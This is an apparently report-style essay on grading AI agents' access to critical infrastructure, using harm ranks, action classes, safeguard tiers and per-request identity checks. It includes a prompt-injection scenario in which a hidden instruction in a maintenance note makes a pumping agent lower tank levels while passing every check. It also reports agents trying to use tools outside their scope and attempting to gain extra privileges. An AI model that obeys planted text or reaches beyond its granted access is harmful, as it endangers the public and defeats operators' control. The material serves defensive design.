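The worst consequence alone sets the rank, so a system that could kill one patient is H3 even if it never causes an outage. Time matters most at the boundary between H2 and H3, because a system stays at H2 if staff can reliably notice a dangerous fault and stop it before anyone dies. The warning has to reach them by a route the agent cannot alter, since false readings from the agent could otherwise hide the fault until it is too late to stop it.

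Protection functions do not lower a rank, because they make an accident less likely but, as in IEC's example, may not make it less severe. Lowering the rank would also be circular, since the rank helps decide whether an agent may touch the protection function. If a float switch lowered the tank's rank, an agent might be allowed to disable the switch because the switch made the tank safe.

This ranking is strict because it treats a plant with three independent interlocks the same as a plant with none. The first plant's owner may reasonably object, but can still take the interlocks into account when deciding which actions to allow an agent and under what safeguards.

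The table applies the scale to six systems. The ranks are judgements about typical installations, and a particular site could differ.

| System | Worst credible harm | Chance to stop or reverse it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller of one 20 MW solar farm | Lost income for the owner | Repairs restore output | H1 |
| Pump controller for one town's water tank | Flooded street or dry taps | Hours to intervene | H2 |
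| One infusion pump | Death of one patient | Minutes to intervene, irreversible | H3 |
| Server that controls thousands of infusion pumps | Many deaths | Minutes to hours, irreversible | H4 |
| Control centre for a regional grid | Long blackout that stops water and hospital services | Minutes to intervene, days to restore | H4 |
| National system that settles payments between banks | Halted or false payments across the economy | Delays recoverable, false payments less so | H4 |

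The infusion pump ranks above the town's water pump although it serves only one person, because an overdose can kill within minutes, while the town has hours to respond. The server that sends settings to the infusion pumps ranks higher still, although it has no contact with patients and may look to the hospital's IT department like any other server. If it sent a wrong setting to 2,000 pumps and one patient in a hundred received a fatal dose before the nurses noticed, twenty people would die. Setting the server's permissions by the class of the pumps would overlook this larger harm.

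The regional grid shows a weakness in the scale. Almost any regional blackout affects waterworks and hospitals, so if every knock-on effect counted as spread, almost none would rank H3. A workable test is whether the blackout outlasts the other services' backup supplies. If hospitals and waterworks have two days of generator fuel, a one-day blackout stays at H3 and a five-day blackout reaches H4. The control centre ranks H4 because a failure there could credibly cause the longer blackout.

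Payment settlement's rank is the least certain of the six. Nobody dies when payments between banks stop for an hour, and the banks can send most of them later. The H4 rank is based on a stoppage long enough that fuel suppliers and food distributors stop delivering because they cannot get paid. An operator that could show how its banks would clear a backlog of several days might argue for a lower rank.

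### The trouble with multiplying scores

Many organisations would score each attribute from 1 to 4 and multiply the scores. These scores are ordinal, which means they show only order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not measurably twice as bad, so multiplying the scores only appears more precise than picking the worst consequence.

Suppose a company scores severity from 1 (nuisance) to 4 (death) and the number of people affected from 1 (one person) to 4 (a million), then multiplies the two. A fatal overdose (4 × 1) gets the same score as a wrong line on a million water bills (1 × 4). The company could separate them by scoring death as 10 instead of 4, which keeps the severity scale in the same order, but the result would then depend on the number somebody chose for death.

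Risk matrices, which are tables that combine frequency and severity ratings to set a priority, have related problems. Companies use them for risks ranging from those on building sites to terrorism. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematical properties and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). It may give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

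A risk matrix can give the less costly of two failures the higher rating, as an invented example shows. In this matrix, a failure counts as frequent if it occurs more than once in ten years, and major if it costs more than €1 million. Failure A occurs 11 times a century and costs €1.1 million each time, so it is both frequent and major and gets the top rating. Failure B occurs 9 times a century and costs €20 million each time, so it is major but not frequent and gets a lower rating. Yet B costs an average of €1.8 million a year, compared with €121,000 for A. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) includes a similar example from Cox's work, involving two environmental hazards and a US military standard.

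Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises, because it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Infrastructure has many hazards of this kind, since small faults happen every week and regional blackouts are rare.

The harm ranks avoid some of these problems because they leave out frequency and involve no multiplication, but other problems remain. An accident with ten deaths and one with ten thousand both fall in H4, and two engineers may disagree about which harm is credible. Cox also warns that categories are a poor basis for dividing money between safety measures. The ranks are better suited to the narrower task of deciding the minimum safeguards a system needs before an agent may use it. Engineers should write down the reasons for each rank so that a colleague who disagrees can tell which assumption to challenge.

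### Many small systems under one controller

The solar farm in the table is H1 on its own, but a company that buys an agent to run solar farms probably has more than one. At 20 MW each, 75 farms produce 1,500 MW, enough for NERC to rate a shared control centre as medium. Under shared control, one mistake can switch off all the farms together, perhaps faster than other power plants can make up the loss. MITRE makes the related recommendation to look for places where a disruption of AI can scale.

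NERC's addition works for equipment under one control centre, but it does not account for separate owners using the same supplier, password or, in future, agent. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) explains that most of the grid's control systems are rated low-impact and have to meet fewer security requirements, yet a coordinated attack on many of them could have a much greater combined effect. The standard it approves requires owners of low-impact systems to authenticate remote users, protect those users' login details in transit and detect malicious communications. Two members of the public objected that detection achieves little without firmer duties to respond. FERC approved the standard anyway, pointing out that owners already need incident response plans.

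Poland had such an attack on 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national cyber incident team, attackers damaged control equipment at the grid connections of at least 30 wind and solar farms. The companies that run the local grids lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, though the farms kept generating. The sites lacked ordinary safeguards. Remote access needed only a password, many devices still had their factory-set login details, and CERT Polska had information that companies in the industry commonly use the same accounts at several sites. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, which is another reason not to rank a site lower because it has such devices.

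The case is weaker evidence for the aggregation problem than the number of sites suggests. CERT Polska reports that the Polish grid would have remained stable at the time even if all 30 farms had stopped generating, so thirty H1 systems did not add up to an H3 system that day. As far as the report shows, the farms shared weaknesses but had no single controller. Still, the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation at every affected site, and the outcome might have been different with several hundred farms or less spare capacity on the grid. The total has to be worked out for each case, in megawatts, patients or payments, because the number of sites is a poor measure of harm.

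The same campaign provides stronger evidence about how an attack can spread between sites. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed in August that the attackers had also used one of the wind farms to reach a smaller plant, which produces electricity and supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that both sites had equipment on a private mobile network run by the local grid company, and that this network allowed any device to connect to any other. The missing safeguards were isolation between devices and a changed password on the plant's controller. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the treatment of process water. Staff first blamed maintenance contractors, but they restored the plant quickly and no customer lost heat or electricity.

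On its own, that wind farm would be H1. Neither its owner nor the heating plant's engineers had any reason to think about the other site. Yet an agent with broad network access at the farm could have found the same path without any attacker, for example while looking for a device that had stopped responding. An agent's rank should therefore reflect the system it can reach whose failure could cause the most harm, or everything it can change at once if the total harm could be worse.

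Rankings are harder to keep up to date when they cover AI agents. NERC requires grid companies to review their ratings at least every 15 months, which suits substations and power lines. But an agent's reach can change in an afternoon, when somebody connects a new tool or gives it a second site to manage, so its operator would have to recheck its rank before each change.

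## Ranking what an agent may do, and combining the two rankings

The access rules need a second ranking, for actions, because actions on the same system can carry very different risks. In a grid control centre, which has a harm rank of H4, one agent might read the grid's frequency, which drops when demand exceeds generation. Another might open a breaker, a large switch that can disconnect a power line or a whole town. If access depended only on the harm rank, the operator would have to either apply the safeguards for opening a breaker to every reading or let agents open breakers as freely as they take readings.

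### Five classes of action

All five examples in the table come from the same control centre.

| Class | What the agent does | Example | What can still stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Takes in data and changes nothing | Reads the grid's frequency | Nothing to stop |
| A2 Recommend | Gives advice or a summary that a person acts on | Advises an operator to open a breaker on an overloaded line | The operator, limits, protection functions |
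| A3 Act inside fixed limits | Sends commands within limits that it cannot change | Opens a breaker from a list that engineers have approved | Limits, protection functions |
| A4 Change limits, logic or configuration | Alters how the system treats later commands | Raises the load at which the system counts a line as overloaded | Protection functions |
| A5 Change or disable a protection function | Alters the last defence | Switches off the relay that disconnects an overloaded line | Nothing in the plant |

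The order follows the last column, since each class from A2 on leaves fewer defences if the agent is wrong. An operator can ignore bad advice. A bad command needs nobody's approval, but a limit may reject it. Once an agent has changed the limits, the system may accept commands from anyone that it would previously have rejected. An agent that switches off a protection relay may do no visible damage for weeks, until a fault occurs and the relay does not respond.

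ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The harm rank already covers much of impact and reversibility, and likelihood is as hard to estimate for an action as for a system, so the five classes use none of the three directly. The agencies also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. Designers or operators should also assign each action's class, because an agent that could label its own command a recommendation would escape the stricter rules.

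An agent's class depends on what its connection permits, regardless of its task. If an agent connects through a gateway that accepts both readings and commands and cannot restrict the agent to readings, the agent belongs in A3 or higher, even if its only job is to read one pressure.

A4 covers the plant's limits, such as a line's rated load. It does not let an agent change its own permissions or operating envelope, and no harm rank should. ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges.

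### Borderline cases

Suppose an agent at a waterworks recommends set points, and the operator has accepted the last 300, usually within two seconds. The agent is formally in A2, but nobody is deciding whether to follow its advice, so it is in effect sending the commands itself and belongs in A3. The acceptance rate alone does not prove this, because an operator who checked 300 good recommendations would also accept them all. The better test is whether the operator has time to check the advice against a source other than the agent, such as the depth gauge, and does so.

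The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI tools that aviation companies use. A tool may not need formal qualification if the company fully and independently verifies its output. If the company relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

Reading data can also disturb a plant, because some old controllers have little spare computing power to answer requests. In an invented example, a PLC can answer 20 requests a second without delaying its control loop. The SCADA server requests one reading every 5 seconds, but an agent looking for the cause of a fault requests 200 a second, and the PLC starts switching its pump late. That agent belongs in A3, with a cap on its requests as the fixed limit. It would return to A1 if it read the same values from the historian.

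Changing an alarm threshold is normally A4, because an alarm does not force anything into a safe state. The change belongs in A5 when the harm rank depends on the alarm's warning. For example, the town's water tank ranks H2 only because staff have hours to notice a fault and stop it, and they may notice it through the alarm.

### What the published autonomy scales grade

Engineers graded automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Such scales mostly grade how much a person is involved rather than what an action could change.

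The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 sketches notional levels of AI use in nuclear plants, from 0 (no AI) to 4. At level 1, AI assists people with matters that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. At level 2, a person vets and carries out AI recommendations that could affect safety, security or control. At level 3, the AI decides and operates under human oversight, and at level 4 it does so without any. The scale therefore grades both the possible consequences, which grow between levels 1 and 2, and the person's role, which shrinks from level 2 to level 4.

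EASA grades AI systems by how much authority they are given. At level 1, a person makes every decision and carries out every action, with support from the AI. At level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, while a person keeps full oversight and can override it. At level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved. The current version of the scale also has a level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information but has no link to decision-making.

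*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents on five levels by the user's role. The user of a level 1 agent is an operator who directs the work. At higher levels the user becomes a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer, who can read the agent's activity logs and shut it down but not otherwise intervene. ARC uses these levels to rank the risk of agents that companies build for themselves.

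Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, so it has high autonomy and low agency. They add that an agent which needs one simple approval to complete a risky task may be about as dangerous as one that needs none. Both are reasons not to base access rules on autonomy alone.

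Reavis (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers a tentative scale from 0, where the AI only informs people, to 5, where it sets its own goals. At level 3, for example, an agent might approve expenses up to $1,000 and pass larger ones to a person.

The table places two hypothetical agents on each scale by judgement, as if all the scales applied to an electricity grid. Both agents work unattended, but one only records the grid's frequency and the other opens breakers.

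| Scale | What it grades | Records frequency | Opens breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, 0 to 4 | Who decides, and whether the AI could affect safety | 1 | 4 |
| EASA, 0 to 3 | Authority of the system | 0 | 3 |
| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | Role of the user | 5 | 5 |
| Reavis, 0 to 5 | Human approval and supervision | 0 | 3 or 4 |
| Action classes, A1 to A5 | What the action changes | A1 | A3, if fixed limits apply |

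Feng and colleagues' scale gives both agents the same level. That is fine for the scale's purpose, which is designing how people and agents work together, but an operator who used it to set permissions would treat an agent that writes logs the same as one that operates a switch.

Reavis writes that autonomy alone does not determine risk. He suggests a "capability-control matrix" that would match controls to levels of autonomy and types of capability. He adds that some combinations may be inadvisable and asks whether any AI should have level 4 autonomy over actions that affect physical systems, but leaves the answer to each organisation.

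EASA already ranks an application's criticality separately from the AI's authority. It uses aviation's existing assurance levels to rank criticality, and varies its requirements with both rankings. Its March 2024 guidance also rules out some applications for now. EASA will initially not accept aircraft components that use machine learning trained on labelled examples at assurance levels A or B, the two strictest. It will accept those trained on unlabelled data only at level D. These exclusions apply whatever the AI's authority. They may change, since EASA (2026) put a new version of the guidance, extended to level 3, out for comment until August.

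### Four access tiers

The illustrative scheme has four tiers of safeguards. Each tier includes everything in the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Safeguards it adds |
|---|---|
| T1 | An identity of the agent's own, least privilege, and a log |
| T2 | A short-lived permission that a separate service checks at each request; one-way data or a broker |
| T3 | An independent operating envelope, a tested fallback, and immediate revocation of access |
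| T4 | Approval of each action by two people |

T1 deals with agents that use an engineer's credentials. If the agent has its own account, investigators can tell its actions from the engineer's, and the account can have fewer rights than hers.

Under T2, permissions expire so that they don't outlast their purpose. An agent that may adjust one pump this afternoon loses that permission this evening, and a separate service checks each request against the agent's current permissions. T2 also removes the agent's direct connection to the plant. For A1 and A2, the plant can send data out over a one-way link. From A3 on, the agent has to send commands in, so it needs a broker, an intermediate server that passes on only the kinds of request on its list.

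T3 protects the plant when the account is genuine and the agent has permission, but the request is wrong. The envelope blocks the request, the operator can cut the agent off at once, and the plant can run without the agent.

T4 adds human judgement, which helps only if both people examine the request. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well when the stakes are high. Unlike that guidance, T4 does not count agreement between agents as approval, because agents built on the same model may share the same error.

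The agencies recommend most of the measures in T1 and T2 but do not divide them into tiers. They advise checking an agent's identity and authorisation at every request, with no exception for harmless systems, so T1 is laxer than their advice.

### The matrix

The matrix gives the tier for each combination of harm rank and action class.

| | A1 Read | A2 Recommend | A3 Act inside fixed limits | A4 Change limits, logic or configuration | A5 Change or disable protection |
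|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | T1 | T1 | T2 | T2 | T3 |
| H2 | T1 | T2 | T3 | T3 | Prohibited |
| H3 | T2 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Prohibited |
| H4 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The safeguards in the matrix never weaken from left to right or from top to bottom. If they did, operators would have an incentive to understate how safe a system is or to give an agent more power than it needs.

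Reading moves up to T2 at H3, because detailed data about a critical plant are useful to an attacker and a one-way link keeps the agent's requests away from fragile controllers. Recommending needs T3 at H4 because, although advice moves no equipment, an operator who follows bad advice in a regional control centre could black out several cities. An envelope can test advice as well as commands, for example with a separate program that blocks a switching plan if it would overload another line. The fallback for recommending is a control room that has practised working without the agent.

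In A3, the limits on an H1 system can be ordinary settings in the equipment, such as a maximum output. From H2 on, an independent envelope has to enforce them.

A5 is allowed only at H1. Harm ranks are assigned without counting protection functions, so an H1 system could cause no more than cost and nuisance even with every protective device removed. Protective devices at H1 protect equipment or income, so an agent might be allowed, for example, to raise the temperature at which a solar farm's inverter shuts down, within the manufacturer's range. At H2 and above, the device may protect a person, so it has to work even when the agent is wrong.

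In a prohibited cell, the agent can't make the change, but people still can. An agent may draft new controller logic for an H4 system, which counts as a recommendation and needs T3. Engineers then test the draft and load it. If they load it without reading it, the agent has in effect made an A4 change.

Multiplying the two numbers would produce nearly the same matrix but get important cases wrong. Disabling a protection function at H2 would score 10, and opening a breaker at H4 would score 12. Yet the matrix prohibits the first and allows the second under T4, because two approvals and an envelope can catch a bad command, while nothing in the plant replaces a missing protection function. Acting at H2 and recommending at H3 would both score 6, although only the recommendation passes through an operator.

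### Two requests

Suppose an agent at a waterworks asks to raise the set point of a town's tank from 3 metres to 3.5. The harm rank is H2 because the agent can reach only this tank. The action rank is A3 because the new set point is below the fixed limit of 3.8 metres. For H2 and A3, the matrix requires T3.

The agent signs in under its own account, with permission for this tank until the evening. A separate service checks the permission, and the broker passes the command on. A device the agent cannot access confirms that 3.5 is below 3.8 and that the day's changes are within their allowed total. The operator can cut the agent off with one switch and has practised running the tank without it. The pump starts without anyone having to approve the change.

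If the agent asks for 3.9 metres, the device rejects the command. No tier allows the agent to raise the 3.8-metre limit, because that limit is part of the agent's own envelope. An engineer can still raise the limit if she decides that the tank can safely hold more.

The other request comes from an agent in a regional grid's control centre. A line is carrying too much power, and the agent asks to open a breaker that engineers have put on its approved list. This is A3 on an H4 system, so the request needs T4. Two operators each take two minutes to examine it. If the line can carry the overload for fifteen minutes, they have time even if they examine the request one after the other.

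If the line can carry the overload for only thirty seconds, T4's approvals take too long. Urgent, predictable work like this should stay with a protection relay, which can do the job without an agent. Engineers can check the relay's rule beforehand, which makes it a better choice than dropping the approvals so that the agent can act in time. The agent can meanwhile keep reading the frequency under T2, which doesn't require approval for each reading.

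### Cells that another designer might change

Some cells follow closely from the definitions. It is hard to justify letting an agent switch off the protection functions of a system that could kill many people, and even the most harmless read access needs an account and a log. Several other cells are judgement calls.

A stricter designer would probably first prohibit A5 at H1. The column would then contain a single rule that staff could remember, but solar farms would lose some convenience. The same designer might move A4 at H2 from T3 to T4, because a changed configuration stays in force and may go unnoticed longer than a wrong command. Recommending at H3 could move from T2 to T3 wherever staff are too busy to check the advice.

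Acting at H4 is the most contestable permission in the matrix. A designer who took literally the ASD's ACSC advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would forbid it, leaving most of the H1 row and perhaps a few readings elsewhere. A laxer designer might let an agent switch 5 MW under T3 but require two approvals for 500 MW, which is reasonable only if the envelope also limits the total. That designer might also allow A4 at H4 under T4 for changes that engineers have first tried on a simulator.

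The T3 for acting at H3 carries the most risk for a single person. It lets an agent adjust, without human approval, something that could kill a patient, so the patient's safety depends on whether engineers set the envelope correctly. Moving the cell to T4 would require two people to approve every change. At one change every ten minutes, that is 288 approvals a day for one patient, and staff would soon approve them without reading them.

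## Identifying the agent and checking each request

Every tier in the matrix requires an agent to have its own identity, and from T2 upward a separate service also checks each request. That check has to cover more than an ordinary login does, because the agent acts for a person and may hold permissions that the person lacks.

### From the agent to the pump house

Suppose an operator at a waterworks asks an agent at noon to prepare for a hot afternoon. The agent decides to raise the set point of tank 4 to 3.5 metres. It sends a request to the checking service, with proof of the operator's identity and its own. The service must check six things before the broker passes the command to the PLC.

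| Point to settle | In this request | A reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated the task | The operator on shift | She may not change set points herself |
| Which agent is asking | The pumping agent, with its own key | Somebody has revoked the key |
| Which tool it wants | The SCADA gateway | The agent may use only the historian |
| Which function | Change a set point | The agent may only read |
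| Which values | Tank 4, 3.5 metres | The value is above the agent's maximum |
| In what circumstances | An open job for this tank, before 18:00 | The job has closed |

A single refusal stops the request. Many systems check only whether the agent may use a tool, so an agent allowed to use the SCADA gateway can do anything the gateway can do.

The agent's proof of identity should also be hard to steal. A fixed access key works for anyone who has a copy, and a blog post by two NIST staff members, *Back to the Future*, warns that such keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. A safer design gives the agent a private key and makes it sign each request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes tokens of this kind, in which the signature covers details such as the request's time and destination. A thief who captures the token cannot use it without the key.

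According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as having independent identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the rest let them use a person's login.

### What the person, the agent and the situation all allow

Under the six checks, an agent may do only what the person's rights, the agent's rights and the context all permit. In set notation, the effective permission is E = P ∩ A ∩ C, where P is the person's rights, A is the agent's rights and C is what the context allows. The table applies this rule to an invented waterworks with eight tanks.

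| | Set points it covers | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's rights (P) | Tanks 1 to 6 | 3.8 metres |
| Agent's rights (A) | Tanks 4 to 8 | 3.6 metres |
| Today's job, until 18:00 (C) | Tanks 3 to 5 | 3.7 metres |
| Effective permission (E) | Tanks 4 and 5 | 3.6 metres |

The request for 3.5 metres at tank 4 passes. The same request for tank 6 would fail because today's job doesn't include that tank, even though the operator and the agent are both normally allowed to change it.

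Checking the person's rights would have stopped the patching agent from deleting logs for an unauthorised employee. The agent's own rights matter when a chief engineer with access to everything delegates a small job.

The rule also covers handovers, where permissions may shrink but not grow. If the pumping agent passes its job to a second agent with rights over tanks 5 to 8, the second agent can use only tank 5 for that job, and the maximum is still 3.6 metres. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, would require this at every handover and let companies limit the number of handovers.

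### Microsoft's cloud network

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. The system controls agents that help diagnose and resolve faults on a major cloud provider's network, which spans hundreds of data centres. All six authors work at Microsoft, and the network is evidently Microsoft's own.

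Each request carries what the authors call a compound identity. It combines a token from the person who started or delegated the task, the agent's own identity, and the context, such as the incident that prompted the request. The service validates this identity and then works through five layers of permission:

- **Platform:** the requester must belong to an approved security group.
- **Tool:** an agent may, for example, use the service that maps the network but not the one that connects to devices.
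- **Function:** it may read a device's details but not update its configuration.
- **Parameter:** a rule can reject particular values, such as any environment whose name begins with "prod".
- **Context:** the permission may apply only during an active incident and to at most ten devices.

Any layer can refuse the request. The check takes 3.2 milliseconds on average, so an agent that makes 50 requests during a task waits about a sixth of a second in total.

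An agent's model is shown only the tools on its list, but agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they hallucinated capabilities they didn't have. Malik and colleagues conclude that the system must refuse anything not expressly allowed. Most refusals came at the parameter layer. The researchers consider that layer essential because an agent with an unrestricted right to query devices could map the whole network.

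The teams that run each tool write its access rules, in files that other staff can read and must review. A central team wrote the rules for the first three months. After the change, the median time to alter a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. Faster rule changes are useful when an agent's reach can change in an afternoon, but this approach depends on each team knowing enough about security to write sound rules.

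What an agent may do depends heavily on the system, as the paper's access matrix shows.

| System | AI agents | Conventional workflow engine |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Read and write | Read and write |
| Office and development tools | Read and write | Read and write |
| Core platform | Read only | Read and write |
| Network devices, through a proxy | Read only | Read and write |
| Network devices, directly | No access | No access |

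Agents therefore cannot change the production network themselves. If an agent finds a fault that needs a change, it hands the repair to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Playbooks can have write permissions that agents are not allowed to hold. Each of the riskiest production changes needs approval from several people, and agents cannot start that approval process, however good their record.

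This arrangement is stricter than the illustrative matrix, which lets an agent send commands itself under T3 or T4. The practical difference is smaller, because the agent still proposes the repair. If nobody reviews that choice, the agent has in effect acted within fixed limits (A3). A tricked agent could request a well-tested restart of the wrong router, and the playbook would carry it out.

Over eight months, the system governed more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks, and Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes. It blocked all 47 attempts to gain extra privileges that it detected, but others may have gone undetected. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. At the reported 450 agent operations a day, that is one or two wrongful refusals a day, which staff can probably tolerate.

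These results come from a company's account of its own network, with no outside check. A bad configuration there could cut off millions of users, but engineers can usually restore the previous one, and a cloud network differs from an electricity grid or a hospital. There were no unauthorised writes partly because the design gave the agents no permission to write to the core platform or the devices. In the office tools, where they could write, a harmful change within an agent's permissions would have counted as authorised.

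The paper's operation counts are also hard to reconcile. The abstract gives thousands of operations a day for agents and playbooks combined, but the results give 450 a day for agents and 1,474 playbook runs over the measurement period. If that period is the full eight months, playbooks ran about six times a day, and each run would need more than 200 operations to make up the difference.

Malik and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The delegating person must have an active session, which is a problem when something breaks at night. A waterworks could tie its night-time agent to the operator on duty, but staff might also start leaving sessions open, and the person's identity would then prove little. The parameter rules match text patterns, so they can block a name but cannot always describe what makes a change dangerous. The system also doesn't fully deal with agents that rely on each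 other's output.

### What the May 2026 guidance asks for

ASD's ACSC and its partners want similar checks. Each agent should have a cryptographic identity with its own keys or certificates, and a trusted registry should list every agent and its authorised roles. Services should refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry, and operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. This comparison could reveal agents that engineers have installed without approval. Refusing unlisted agents and keys might not be enough to catch them, because an agent working in an engineer's session presents the engineer's credentials.

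The agencies also want agents to prove they are running the expected code, and permissions to tighten automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

They recommend dividing work between roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". At a waterworks, the reader might go through suppliers' manuals and maintenance notes, the orchestrator might plan the pumping, and the actuator might send the set points. The reader is the agent most exposed to planted text, and under this division it cannot control the pumps. Its summary could still carry a planted instruction to the other agents, so it is safer for it to pass on a number in a fixed format than a paragraph of advice.

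These recommendations, and the call for more approval as the stakes rise, are in some tension with the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed that advice would have few high-stakes actions to approve and would rarely need the temporary credentials the agencies recommend for high-impact actions.

The two can be partly reconciled. An agent with a harmless task may run into a dangerous step, such as deleting a record, and the agencies want controls that stop it from moving into riskier work on its own. The advice also seems provisional. The agencies recommend that organisations start with low-risk tasks and extend an agent's access as evaluations justify it. They tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", but they give no test for when these have matured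 and no threshold for low risk.

Taken literally, the advice currently rules out most of the matrix above the lowest tier. Reading a regional grid's detailed data is T2, yet few operators would call those data non-sensitive. Raising the set point of a town's tank is T3, and a failure could leave the town without water. The higher tiers are therefore better understood as the minimum requirements for going beyond the official advice, and meeting them does not make a task low-risk. Microsoft's agents, which read from production network devices, may already go beyond that advice.

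### Proving that somebody delegated the task

The checking service can apply the operator's rights only if it can verify that she delegated the task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with three tokens that extend existing login standards. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. A service that receives the tokens can check that they belong together.

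South and colleagues also recommend writing an agent's permissions as structured rules that list the files, databases or tools it may use, which conventional software can enforce. Telling an agent in plain words to leave "sensitive data" alone is easier, but a model may interpret the phrase differently from one task to the next. A language model can draft the rules from the user's instructions for the user to review. They acknowledge that the user may miss errors in this translation, and they leave testing it to future work. Their design also requires repeated sign-ins and lets the identity provider track which services an agent visits. The tracking would matter less for a waterworks that runs its own identity system than for a private user.

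Delegation becomes harder to verify when an agent reaches a device through other software. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI models to tools and data. An MCP server offers tools to the agent, which is the client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorisation optional, and WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says the July 2026 revision keeps it optional. An operator therefore cannot assume that an MCP server checks permissions.

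When developers use authorisation, the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires each server to accept only tokens issued for that server. It also forbids "token passthrough", in which a server forwards the agent's token to another system. Without these rules, a token for the data historian might also give access to the SCADA gateway.

However, they leave a gap. *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, points out that the protocol covers how an agent gets a token for an MCP server but not how that server should call other systems on the user's behalf. If the waterworks' MCP server logs in to SCADA under its own account, its requests don't identify the operator or the agent. One remedy is to exchange the user's token for a new one that names both the user and the agent, as Microsoft's compound identity does in effect. Otsuka and colleagues find no production-ready standard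 that does this for longer chains, in which one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third.

They list other weaknesses in MCP: once an agent has authenticated to a server, it can use every tool there without a further check, and a tool call carries no verifiable link to the consent that justified it. Companies can reduce the first problem by running a separate server for each level of risk, so that an agent that only reads tank levels never connects to a server that can change them.

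According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision clarifies how a client can request more permissions partway through a task, and that the client should keep those it requested earlier. This prevents the agent from losing access mid-task, but permissions can accumulate over a long task, so an operator who wants T2 should give each permission its own expiry time.

### NIST's work on agent identity

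In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) mostly asks for advice, including how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to bind an agent's identity to the person who approves its actions. It also asks whether permission to see several pieces of data separately covers what an agent produces by combining them. This matters for an agent that could assemble a description of a whole plant.

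The project would lead to a practice guide with examples built in the centre's laboratories. Its possible use cases are office work, security analysis and software development, so it would not directly cover an agent that operates pumps or breakers. The initial project also leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a November conference talk. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still lists its status as soliciting comments. NIST drew on the responses in its follow-up post, where it warns about unprotected keys. It also criticises shared logins, overly broad access and too much reliance on human approval, and argues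 that companies can start with standards they already have.

Otsuka and colleagues disagree. They argue that identity systems made for people cannot simply be extended to agents, which can run as many identical copies and behave differently from one run to the next, and that more engineering alone will not close the gaps. Responses to a separate NIST inquiry fall in between. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

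NIST is more convincing about an operator's own agents on its own network, since Microsoft built its checks largely from existing identity and access tools. For agents that cross company boundaries, Otsuka and colleagues have the stronger argument. When a grid company's agent deals with a turbine supplier's agent, the two companies have no common way to verify who authorised the other's agent. Until they do, it is safer for their staff to exchange the requests.

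### A genuine agent with a planted instruction

Suppose an outsider hides an instruction in a contractor's maintenance note, telling the pumping agent to lower tanks 4 and 5 to half a metre. The agent reads the note and follows the instruction. Its request passes all six checks. The operator did delegate the job, the key is genuine, the agent may change set points at both tanks, and it is only two in the afternoon.

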